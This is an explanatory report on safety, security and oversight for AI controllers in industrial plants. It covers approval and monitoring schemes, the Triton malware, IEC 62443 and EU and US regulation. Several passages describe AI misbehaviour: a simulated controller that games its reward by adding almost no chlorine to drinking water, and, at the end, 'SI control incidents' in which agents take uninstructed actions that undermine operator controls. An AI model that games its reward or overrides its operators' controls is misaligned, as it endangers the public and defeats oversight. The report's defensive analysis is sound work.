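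The operator looked up at the road about a second before the crash. They turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked only afterwards. The NTSB found that the operator had been visually distracted by a mobile phone throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. Uber had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one several months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

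Uber's design therefore relied on the operator for the emergency braking that its software held back. The operator had to watch an automated car for hours and then react within seconds, the kind of task Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier. Telling operators to pay attention was not enough. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test vehicles, monitored operators more closely and kept the factory-fitted braking switched on.

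### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

The right form of human oversight depends largely on how quickly an error can cause harm and how many decisions there are to check.

Requiring a person to approve each action suits decisions that are rare, slow and serious, such as restarting a plant after a shutdown or raising an AI's limits, because the plant can wait while the person checks. Approval works badly for routine control. An AI that acts every five minutes, like Google's cooling system, would need 288 approvals a day, too many for a busy operator to check carefully. The delay can also be dangerous if the equipment needs a correction before the operator gets to the request.

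An operator who approves commands may also no longer count as protection against bad commands. Bridges and colleagues say it is unreasonable to rely on someone to act correctly after their own error started the problem, because tiredness, distraction or a wrong belief may persist. If the tank's operator misreads the level and approves an excessive inflow, they may also dismiss the high-level alarm ten minutes later. A second person could respond to the alarm instead, provided they don't just trust the first person's judgement.

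Having a person monitor the AI, with the power to stop it, suits slower processes that have a safe state. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this for steady operation, where a person can take over if the AI misinterprets something. It could work for a building's heating, or for a slow leak that gives an operator hours to investigate. It works much less well for a car. In the Cruise crash, the car began to drag the pedestrian before remote staff had connected.

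For fast processes, people have to make the important decisions beforehand, when they have time to think. They can set the AI's permitted range, design a filter to enforce it and install an automatic shutdown for when both fail. Someone still has to watch for unexpected behaviour and revise the limits when the plant changes.

One plant can combine all three, and Sharma and Pursiainen expect some systems to switch between them as conditions change. At the tank, fixed limits and the trip would handle an error that could cause an overflow within minutes. The operator would look for leaks and gradual changes. Any new limits for the AI would need approval from someone who had time to study them.

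Under ONR's rule, operators can start a safety system early if they see trouble coming, but they should not be able to cancel it while it is responding correctly to a real demand. The tank's operator could therefore close the inlet at any time, but could not reopen it while the level was above the trip point, even if the AI advised that it was safe.

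## Why do cybersecurity and physical safety practice not fit together?

Safety engineers mostly plan for equipment that breaks and people who make mistakes, while cybersecurity specialists plan for people who cause harm on purpose. Good practice in one field can therefore undermine the other. A security update can invalidate the tests behind a safety approval, and a login rule meant to stop intruders can lock out an operator in an emergency. AI specialists add a third set of methods, and some harmful commands would pass the usual checks of all three groups.

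### How the two disciplines differ

Netkachova and Bloomfield's *Security Informed Safety* describes safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. At the hypothetical tank, a safety engineer protects the neighbours from the liquid, and a security specialist protects the controls from outsiders.

| | Physical safety | Cybersecurity |
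|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | An injury, or a hazard out of control | Someone reads, changes or blocks something without permission |
| Usual cause | Worn parts, design errors, honest mistakes | A person with a purpose |
| How specialists express risk | Expected accidents per year | Often a ranking, such as low, medium or high |
| Software changes | Rare, and only after new tests | Frequent, and urgent once someone finds a flaw |
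| What to do when in doubt | Put the equipment in a safe state | Refuse access or disconnect |

Accidents and attacks need different tools even when they have the same effect. Electrical noise might alter a level reading on its way to the PLC. Engineers can detect this with a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates. But an attacker who alters the reading can also calculate a matching checksum, so detecting the attack requires a code that depends on a secret key. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses this contrast to explain why the two kinds of risk need separate methods.

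Safety and security also differ in how probabilities can be estimated. Engineers can estimate a safety risk from how often a running system enters a dangerous state by chance. With a security flaw, according to *The Notion of Security Risk*, the chance of harm depends on who knows about it. If someone publishes a flaw in a tank's PLC, the danger to the tank rises even though nothing at the plant has changed, so past records are a poor guide. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, adds that a safety authority has to accept the final assessment, which is difficult when the probabilities in it are subjective.

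The safe response to a fault can help an attacker. Netkachova and Bloomfield note that many systems in railways and power plants stop when something goes wrong, which makes it relatively easy to put them out of service. If the tank's trip closes the inlet whenever its sensor looks faulty, an attacker who can imitate a faulty sensor can stop production at will. Nobody gets hurt at the tank, but stopping a town's water supply in the same way could be dangerous.

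### Security levels and SILs

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. According to ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, it covers the whole life of a system, and its use has spread from process plants to buildings, medical devices and transport. Engineers divide a site into zones of equipment with the same security requirements, connected by conduits that carry communication between them. They then give each zone and conduit a target security level (SL).

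The levels run from 1 to 4, like SILs, but the numbers describe different things:

| Level | SIL: how often a safety function fails on demand | SL: what the protection should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Casual or unintended misuse |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of control systems |
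| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The same, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

A trip could meet SIL 3 but only SL 1. It would hardly ever fail by accident, but a moderately skilled attacker might be able to switch it off. Engineers can also choose a different SL for each of seven groups of requirements, such as user identification, system integrity and confidentiality. With five options for each group (including 0, for no requirement), there are 5⁷ = 78,125 possible combinations.

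A 2015 draft of one part of IEC 62443 tried to calculate the SL from the risk, roughly as engineers do for a SIL. Analysts would rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them to get a risk score R. The target level was then

SL = R/4 − 1/4, rounded down, with a maximum of 4.

Under this formula, a release that could kill many people (impact 5) but that analysts considered very unlikely (likelihood 1) would score 5. It would need only SL 1, which doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

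Braband identifies a more basic error, which is that the draft multiplies ratings that only put outcomes in order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product has no meaning. The draft also gave no reason for dividing by 4, and it treated the SL as an amount of risk reduction, while other parts of the series define it by type of attacker. The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again.

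Under a German railway standard, analysts decide which attackers are realistic and rate their resources and knowledge instead of estimating probabilities. For example, an attacker with medium resources and knowledge of the particular system leads to a provisional security level (SL) of 3. The analysts may lower this by one level if the attacker would have to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do only limited harm to safety, but by no more than one level even if several of these apply. Engineers can use the result to decide which attackers to design for, but not to estimate how often an attack will succeed.

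Cybersecurity and physical safety overlap at SL 1, which covers unintended misuse, including operator error. Braband compared SL 1's 41 technical requirements with railway safety practice. Safety standards directly covered more than half, and good practice usually met another quarter. The rest mostly concerned keeping the system available and recording who did what.

### The Triton attack

When engineers multiply the failure probabilities of an alarm and an automatic shutdown, they assume that the two fail independently, but an attacker can disable both. In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they had moved through the plant's office and operational technology (OT) networks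 to reach it.

Schneider Electric made the safety system's controllers. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the attackers designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Bugs in the malware caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the plant down twice, and investigators then found the intruders. If the malware had worked as intended, the plant might have kept running without protection until it needed an emergency shutdown.

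The tank's safety calculation only just meets the owner's limit of 0.0001 overflows a year, and it leaves out the chance that an intruder takes over the AI, the alarm and the trip together and overflows the tank. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 each year, it would add 0.001 overflows a year, ten times the limit. A trip with more reliable parts wouldn't help, because the intruder doesn't have to wait for a part to fail. The owner also couldn't check the 1 in 1,000 figure, because there are too few attacks of this kind to give a rate.

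The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and sending their data through one-way links to the programs that need it. It also recommends an alarm whenever the physical key on a safety controller is set to allow program changes. An AI that checks the tank's trip for wear could receive readings through a one-way link without being able to send anything back.

### An urgent patch

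Schneider released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, about ten months after the second use of Triton. In March 2022, the FBI warned that older, vulnerable versions were still in use. Owners may keep an old version because replacing it is expensive, but the safety approval can also be an obstacle.

Suppose the company that made the tank's trip announces a flaw that lets anyone on the same network change the trip level, and publishes a patch. The security team wants to install the patch within days, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. But the safety engineers tested and approved the old version. IEC 61511 requires them to work out how a change could affect safety before they make it. They then have to test the trip again, and the next planned shutdown is ten weeks away.

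The trip is allowed to fail at most 2 times in 1,000. If there is even a 1 in 100 chance that the untested patch stops the trip from working, installing it would raise the chance of failure to five times that limit. Leaving the flaw unpatched is also dangerous, but nobody can put a reliable probability on an attack in the next ten weeks, so the two teams can't settle the matter by comparing numbers.

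They may be able to avoid the choice by disconnecting the trip from the network until the shutdown, then installing the patch and testing the trip before production restarts. Operators would lose the trip's diagnostic readings for ten weeks, but the level switch could still close the valve. Where equipment has to stay connected, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) suggests other safeguards, such as a firewall that inspects the contents of messages.

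Good design can make such conflicts rarer. Braband recommends separating safety and security certification as far as possible. A railway might then be able to update a security gateway without seeking new approval for its signals, which is useful when contracts require support for more than 25 years.

This separation is harder to achieve inside an AI controller, because retraining it to resist prompt injection may also change how it fills the tank. The security fix then requires new safety tests of the whole controller.

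### An operator locked out

Suppose the tank is filling at its normal maximum rate when the alarm sounds at 3.0 m. The operator has 10.4 minutes to prevent an overflow, but the screen has locked automatically. In a hurry, the operator mistypes the password several times, and the system blocks the account for 15 minutes. The tank overflows more than four minutes before the block ends.

Security guidance already acknowledges this problem. Guidance for PLCnext industrial controllers warns that blocking a user after failed logins could keep them out in an emergency. MITRE's *Account Use Policies* (2019) advises considering equipment that affects safety and availability when setting such rules. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks*, a synopsis of one part of the IEC 62443 series, security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions,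 including emergency procedures. It adds that office security measures, as companies often install them, can cause such losses.

An intruder could also cause the lockout deliberately by entering wrong passwords in the operator's name.

The tank's owner could install a button, wired directly to the shut-off valve, that closes the inlet without a login. Opening the inlet or changing a limit would still require a login. The owner could also lock the control room door instead of the screen, and apply the 15-minute block only to remote logins. Anyone who got into the room could then stop production, but that is a reasonable risk to accept at the tank. A reactor that has to be cooled for hours is harder to protect this way, because there may be no single button that is safe to press.

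An AI controller has an account too, and blocking it can be dangerous. If security software detects unusual behaviour and cuts off the AI just after it has fully opened the inlet, any intruder loses control, but the valve stays open. Blocking the account therefore has to start a conventional control loop or close the inlet. Control engineers have to build this response beforehand, because security staff can't improvise it during an attack.

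### What AI specialists add

AI specialists mainly study the model. In an evaluation, they give it a set of tasks and score its responses. In red teaming, people or other AI systems try to provoke harmful behaviour. According to Koelemij, AI specialists try to make the model trustworthy, while process-safety engineers assume that any controller will eventually be wrong and ask whether the plant would still be safe.

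Engineers can't calculate the risk of an accident from an evaluation score alone. Suppose the tank's AI makes a decision every five minutes and gives the right answer in 99.9% of tests. It makes 105,120 decisions a year, so about 105 would be wrong if the tests matched real conditions. All 105 might be harmless, or several might overflow the tank. Engineers would also need to know which errors are dangerous and how often the conditions that cause them occur.

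In *SoK*, Thapa and colleagues point out that AI security research often assumes testers can examine the model and work offline. Infrastructure operators, however, may have a closed model from a vendor, old equipment and a process that rarely stops.

Some failures don't clearly belong to any group. Suppose engineers switch off the tank's trip for four hours to test it. The test procedure predates the AI and tells operators to keep the level steady. Nobody has told the AI about the test. It forecasts high demand the next morning, so it raises the level from 3.0 m to 3.8 m, which is within its permitted range. If the inlet valve sticks fully open, the operator has about two minutes to respond instead of ten, and the trip is off.

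| Group | What it would normally check | What it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The sender and its permissions | A valid command from a genuine account |
| AI | The model's behaviour in evaluations | The correct response to high demand |
| Process safety | The hazard study and the test procedure | A procedure that was safe before the AI arrived |

The model is working correctly and no intruder has tampered with it, but its command has removed most of the safety margin while the trip is off. Preventing this failure comes closest to being the job of process-safety engineers, because they have to prevent an overflow whatever causes it. But they could miss it unless the AI specialists told them that the model fills the tank ahead of demand. Once both groups know, they can solve the problem with a simple fixed rule that caps the AI's setpoint at 3.0 m whenever the trip is off.

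Koelemij recommends naming an owner for decisions that AI supports, controlling changes to models and their data, and agreeing on shared criteria for risk. Koelemij would keep the existing disciplines but give someone the authority to resolve conflicts between them. Responsibility can also be unclear between companies. In *SoK*'s hypothetical power-grid incident, neither the AI's vendor nor the grid operator is clearly responsible for dealing with the failure, which makes recovery harder.

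### Methods that combine safety and security

In 2019, IEC published a guide to using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, which Europe adopted as CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020). The guide warns that even basic words such as "safety", "security" and "risk" can have different definitions in the two fields. Shortly before the guide came out, Ladkin (2019) explained in *IEC TR 63069* that security specialists are supposed to establish a "security environment", and that safety engineers then analyse hazards assuming that cybersecurity within it is assured.

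This keeps the two jobs separate, but it makes the safety analysis depend on the security work succeeding. *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (Ladkin, 2020) calls the guide's concept of a security environment too strong and its method of analysing security risk incomplete. The Triton attack supports the first criticism, since a safety analysis that assumed the plant's network was secure would have been wrong.

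Other methods bring security into the hazard analysis itself. Netkachova and Bloomfield add security guide words to a HAZOP and security specialists to its team. They found that addressing security explicitly requires changing a significant part of a safety case, including its claims about suppliers and the independence of protective layers.

A security review of a hazard analysis starts from a finished HAZOP. For each dangerous event, the team asks:

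1. Could someone cause this through a computer? An intruder could open the tank's inlet through the AI or the PLC, so the answer is yes.
2. Could someone disable every safeguard through a computer? The alarm is software. If the trip's logic unit is programmable and connected to a network, the answer is yes again.
3. If both answers are yes, can engineers add a safeguard that has no software? A float switch wired directly to the shut-off valve would work. Otherwise, they set a security level that matches the severity of the event.

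The review is quick because the HAZOP has already identified the hazards, but it also inherits the HAZOP's omissions.

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, which Idaho National Laboratory in the United States developed, assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. It has four steps:

1. Managers and engineers choose the few events that would do unacceptable damage, such as an overflow of the tank.
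2. They map everything that each event depends on, including equipment, software, suppliers, staff and documents.
3. They work out how an attacker could use those dependencies to cause the event, and what the attacker would need to know.
4. They change the plant so that the attack fails or does less damage, and look for ways to detect it early.

The last step often leads to physical changes. The tank's owner could fit a narrower inlet pipe that passes at most 0.04 m³/s. With 0.02 m³/s flowing out, the level could rise by only 0.4 mm per second and would take about 42 minutes to go from 3.0 m to overflow, instead of 10.4. No software could override the pipe, so it would limit a hacker, a faulty AI and a careless operator equally. But the tank would also refill more slowly after a busy day.

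William Young and Nancy Leveson extended STPA to security in a method called STPA-Sec. Analysts start from the same dangerous commands but look for deliberate as well as accidental causes. The AI might open the inlet when the tank level is high because a reading is old or falsified, because someone has altered the training data, or because the reward favours a full tank. All of these causes lead to the same requirement, that the inlet must close when the level is high, whatever the AI commands. Analysts need to know how an AI can fail, so the team should include an AI specialist.

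Support for these methods comes mainly from worked examples and pilot projects. These can show that a team found a weakness it had missed, but not that plants using the method have fewer accidents. That would be hard to prove because destructive attacks are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the plants suffer fewer than one such attack per 1,000 plant-years, researchers would need about 3,000 plant-years without an attack. Even then, the plants might have avoided attack only because attackers chose other targets. The case for a change such as the narrower pipe is stronger, because engineers can calculate its effect directly.

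### Does IEC 62443 already deal with AI?

Scott Reynolds is a past president of the International Society of Automation, which develops the IEC 62443 standards jointly with IEC. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he said that companies following the standards "should have little risk from embedded AI", meaning AI built into control software. He reasoned that zones and conduits allow only the communication that the owner has explicitly permitted, so they block AI that tries to contact anything outside its zone. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, an equipment maker, similarly argued that AI doesn't fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity.

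This is a good argument about data leaks and outside attackers. If a software update adds a cloud-based assistant to the tank's operator display, the zone's rules can stop the assistant from sending out plant data or receiving commands. The same article cites an IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Better access control would probably have prevented some of those breaches.

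However, people can carry information around a network barrier. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Managers at all but one reported that staff used AI tools without approval, sometimes on personal devices. An engineer could ask a chatbot on a phone for a new alarm limit and type the answer into the control system, and the zone's rules would allow the change because the engineer is authorised. The interviews revealed no major incidents and no unapproved use of AI in safety-critical tasks. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also warn that new AI features in approved software can add risks that nobody has assessed.

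Reynolds's argument is weakest for AI that controls equipment, because such AI can do harm without communicating outside its zone. The tank's AI and the PLC that moves the inlet valve may well share a zone, and if they don't, the owner has to permit a conduit between them. Either way, the owner has explicitly allowed the AI to send commands to the PLC. The rules would therefore not have stopped the AI from filling the tank while the trip was off, nor would they stop a controller with a badly designed reward from adding almost no chlorine to drinking water.

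IEC 62443 covers unintended misuse as well as intruders, at Security Level 1 (SL 1), and IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013) requires input checks and predictable outputs. An input check could reject an inflow of 5 m³/s as impossible. To recognise when 0.10 m³/s is dangerous, it would also need the tank's current level and the safe limit for that level, which comes from the hazard analysis.

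## What do laws and regulators require?

Most binding duties on owners of AI controllers come from older laws on workplaces, chemical plants, aircraft and drinking water, which apply whether or not the controller is AI. The EU has also passed rules specifically for AI, but the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the main federal guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) is voluntary. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that the use of AI in US critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to protect against its risks.

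### When is a controller high-risk in the EU?

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as a lift, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

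The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's definition of "safety component" in July 2026. An AI system now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

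Suppose a waterworks uses AI to set the chlorine dose and save chemicals. The AI would be a safety component, even though its purpose is optimisation, because people could fall ill if it stopped adding chlorine. An AI that only forecasts the waterworks' electricity bill would not be a safety component.

The amended articles don't specify whether a failure "would endanger" people when a separate safety trip would prevent the accident. The AI still needs scrutiny in such cases, because how reliable the trip has to be depends on how often the AI fails. But a vendor might argue that a reliable trip makes its AI low-risk. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI, which may clarify such cases.

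Annex III doesn't list chemical plants, so the AI controller on the hypothetical tank would not be high-risk under it, even though an error could release hazardous liquid. The same would be true of a controller like the one at Yokkaichi if a company installed it in Europe. Either controller could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment. EU law on major accident hazards also applies to many chemical plants, whether or not AI controls them.

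A provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, can also conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system, and regulators can ask to see it.

### What high-risk status requires

The provider of a high-risk system has to:

- find and reduce risks throughout the system's life
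- use suitable data for training and testing
- write technical documentation and instructions for use
- make the system record events automatically
- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, for example by including a backup or a fail-safe plan.

The company that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the AI, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

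These duties resemble a safety case, but the Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate as a safety integrity level (SIL) does. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the AI before it controls a pump or valve. The quality of the assessment therefore depends heavily on technical standards, which are late.

### When the EU rules start

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Union postponed them because the standards and many national authorities were not ready.

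| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and equivalent requirements for machinery |

Many older systems will be exempt even after these dates. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of an AI controller to a private gas supplier in November 2027, the vendor can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives the vendor a reason to keep an old design even if a new one would be safer. The Omnibus doesn't state whether retraining a neural network on new plant data counts as a significant design change.

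### Machinery that keeps learning

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation will replace the directive that now governs machines such as industrial robots. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before the manufacturer can sell them.

Suppose a factory robot uses a camera and a neural network to stop its arm when someone comes close. If the network counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer can't approve it alone. If the network only plans the arm's route and a conventional laser scanner stops the arm, this requirement wouldn't apply, because the network isn't performing the safety function.

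The Regulation also prohibits self-evolving control systems from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded and kept available for a year. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so manufacturers may dispute whether the term covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

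The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally going to apply to machinery as well. The Omnibus removed most of that overlap and instructed the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. Until then, manufacturers will be subject to the Regulation's own provisions on machine learning but not to the AI Act's more detailed ones on data, logging and oversight.

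### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most specific government advice on AI in OT is the guidance that CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Owners should learn how AI can fail, for example by becoming less accurate as the plant changes. They should agree with vendors on who is responsible for what, and make sure staff can still run the equipment by hand.
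2. **Consider whether the plant needs AI.** Owners should first check whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should protect the plant's data and negotiate contracts that make vendors disclose AI features and let the owner switch them off.
3. **Set up governance and testing.** Owners should test the AI away from the live plant before using it there. They should also decide how badly it has to perform before the plant goes back to conventional control.
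4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Owners should list every AI component and log its inputs and outputs. The log should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. Safety procedures and emergency plans should cover the ways the AI can fail.

The guidance advises owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. It doesn't specify how much active control is too much. The AI at Yokkaichi moves valves without human approval, which conflicts with a strict reading of the guidance. A looser reading may allow this because an operator can switch the AI off.

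The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Owners could still let a language-model agent change ordinary setpoints, but those changes can affect safety too, as when the tank's AI raised the level during the trip test.

In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) recommended sending data out of the plant to a separate AI system where appropriate. The AI would then have no route into the plant's controls.

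The guidance states that it does not "impose requirements" and that all actions under it are voluntary, although older safety laws may require some of the same steps as its four principles. CISA and its partners also acknowledge that existing international AI standards mostly concern office computing, so an owner who wants to follow them may find little that applies to a plant.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

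NIST published a draft of its revised guide to OT security on 21 September 2026 and accepted comments until 30 November. The draft adds water systems, building automation, farming, freight rail and ships to the introduction, and expands the advice on monitoring networks. NIST does not list AI among the main changes. A final version could still help protect an AI controller from intruders, but it would not prevent the controller from making mistakes.

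A separate NIST project deals with AI directly. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which would adapt NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. The profile is meant to help operators tell developers what they need, including predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and performance that declines gradually instead of failing suddenly. Examples include robots with conventional fail-safe controllers and optimisation software that alerts supervisors when conditions get worse.

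The profile could help a water utility that knows its pumps but doesn't know what to ask an AI vendor. But NIST doesn't appear to have released a draft as of early December 2026, and companies will be free to ignore the final version.

### Four sectors compared

Nuclear and aviation regulators can stop a new control system before anyone uses it, while water and building regulators more often check the results afterwards.

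Under British nuclear site licences, operators must classify each modification to a plant by how much it could affect safety. The nuclear regulator, the ONR, can require operators to get its consent before they start a modification or move to its next stage. When a safety system depends on software, the ONR expects evidence that the developers followed a rigorous process, and separate evidence from independent checks. Developers of a neural network would struggle to provide the evidence about process because the network has no written specification.

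A manufacturer needs a certificate for an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The EU is adding AI to this system instead of creating a separate approval. *Article 108* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, began consulting on detailed guidance for trustworthy AI.

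Regulators can miss serious defects when they approve a system before it enters use. The US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX even though MCAS, part of its flight-control software, relied on a single sensor. Requiring approval gives a regulator outside the company a chance to find a dangerous design, but only if the company explains the design properly and the regulator examines it.

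Water regulation in the United States focuses on the water that leaves the plant. Federal rules limit contaminants and set minimum levels of disinfectant, but they don't require federal approval of the software that sets the dose. States usually review the design of treatment plants, and some also review plans to run them unattended. Federal law requires all but the smallest community water systems to assess risks to their automated controls every five years. A utility could therefore assess an AI controller itself and start using it without federal review.

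Buildings have even less oversight of this kind. Building codes cover hazards such as fires and faulty lifts, but an owner can usually let AI adjust heating or ventilation without a regulator's approval. This is reasonable for an office, where a mistake usually causes only discomfort, but less so for a hospital or laboratory, where ventilation may protect people from infections or poisonous fumes.

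NIST has written about cybersecurity in the water sector in *Securing Water and Wastewater Operational Technology Environments* (Tang, 2026) and in buildings in *NIST Releases Tips & Tactics for Building Automation & Control System Cybersecurity* (Stouffer, 2026). NIST regulates neither sector, so it can't stop a utility or a landlord from installing a controller.

The difference between the sectors partly reflects how much harm one failure can do. A nuclear accident can affect a whole region, whereas most faults in a building's heating affect only the people inside. But a failure at a large waterworks can also harm a whole city. The simulated controllers that learned to add almost no chlorine show how an optimiser could do this without breaking any equipment. Prior approval would slow the adoption of useful AI, and small utilities may be unable to afford it. A compromise would be to require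 approval only when AI can change something that directly protects health, such as the disinfectant dose.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, so an AI controller there is subject mainly to general safety law. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The tank's owner would find it hard to justify leaving out a separate float switch, because the switch is cheap and an overflow could injure people.

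Sites that store large quantities of dangerous substances have further duties under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. The most hazardous sites have to send regulators a safety report and review it before making a change that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. Whether these duties apply to the tank depends on what the liquid is and how much of it the site holds. If they do, giving an AI control of the inflow could require a revised report, although the regulations don't mention AI.

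British law therefore covers the tank, which is not on the EU AI Act's list of critical infrastructure. The weakness of British law is that the owner has to work out what is reasonably practicable for a neural network, with few finished standards to follow.

### Which failures do companies have to report?

Suppose the tank's AI opens the inlet fully by mistake, with no attacker involved. If the trip works, this is a near miss, but if it fails, the tank overflows, perhaps without injuring anyone. The table shows what triggers a report under some of the main rules.

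| Rule | What triggers a report | Can a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | An event that compromises data or computer-based services and causes, or could cause, severe disruption or losses | Sometimes |
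| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | An event that significantly disrupts an essential service, or could do so | Yes |
| EU aviation reporting rules | An event that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety | Yes |
| UK workplace reporting rules (RIDDOR) | Certain deaths, injuries and illnesses, and listed dangerous events | Only if listed |
| US Chemical Safety Board rule | A chemical release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage | No |
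| US rules on hazardous releases | A release into the environment above a set quantity | No |
| US drinking-water rules, for surface water | Less than 0.2 mg of disinfectant per litre in water entering the network | Yes, nobody has to fall ill |

None of these rules requires an attacker, and several apply without an injury. They differ mainly in how much has to go wrong first.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems don't start until December 2027. After that, a provider will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. Such a disruption counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI error shut down a waterworks for half a day and engineers then restarted it, the provider might not have to report it under the AI Act. The waterworks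 might still have to notify its regulator within 24 hours under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, if its government has designated it as a critical entity.

The owner may have to report an overflow at the tank under the chemical rules. At full inflow, the tank would spill 0.08 m³ per second, or 4.8 m³ in a minute. If the liquid is as dense as water, that is about 10,600 pounds (4.8 tonnes). The highest US reporting threshold for hazardous substances is 5,000 pounds, so the owner would have to report a one-minute spill immediately if the liquid is on the federal list and escapes into the environment. In the UK, the owner has to report an escape that could injure someone, even if nobody is hurt.

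The drinking-water rule would also require utilities to report the effects of some AI errors early. If an AI controller at a US plant that treats river water let the disinfectant fall below 0.2 mg per litre, the utility would have to tell the state by the end of the next business day. But all these reporting triggers are based on effects, so a regulator could receive the report without learning that an AI had chosen the dose.

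A near miss at a chemical plant is much less likely to reach a regulator. US workplace rules for highly hazardous chemicals require employers to investigate any incident that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. They have to start the investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years, but they don't have to send it to the government. If the tank's trip stopped an overflow caused by the AI, the owner might have a detailed report that nobody else using the same AI controller ever sees.

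New US guidance defines failures caused by the AI itself. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a September executive order told agencies to use it for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. One example is manipulating physical actuators without authorization. The definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because in those cases an attacker instructed the agent.

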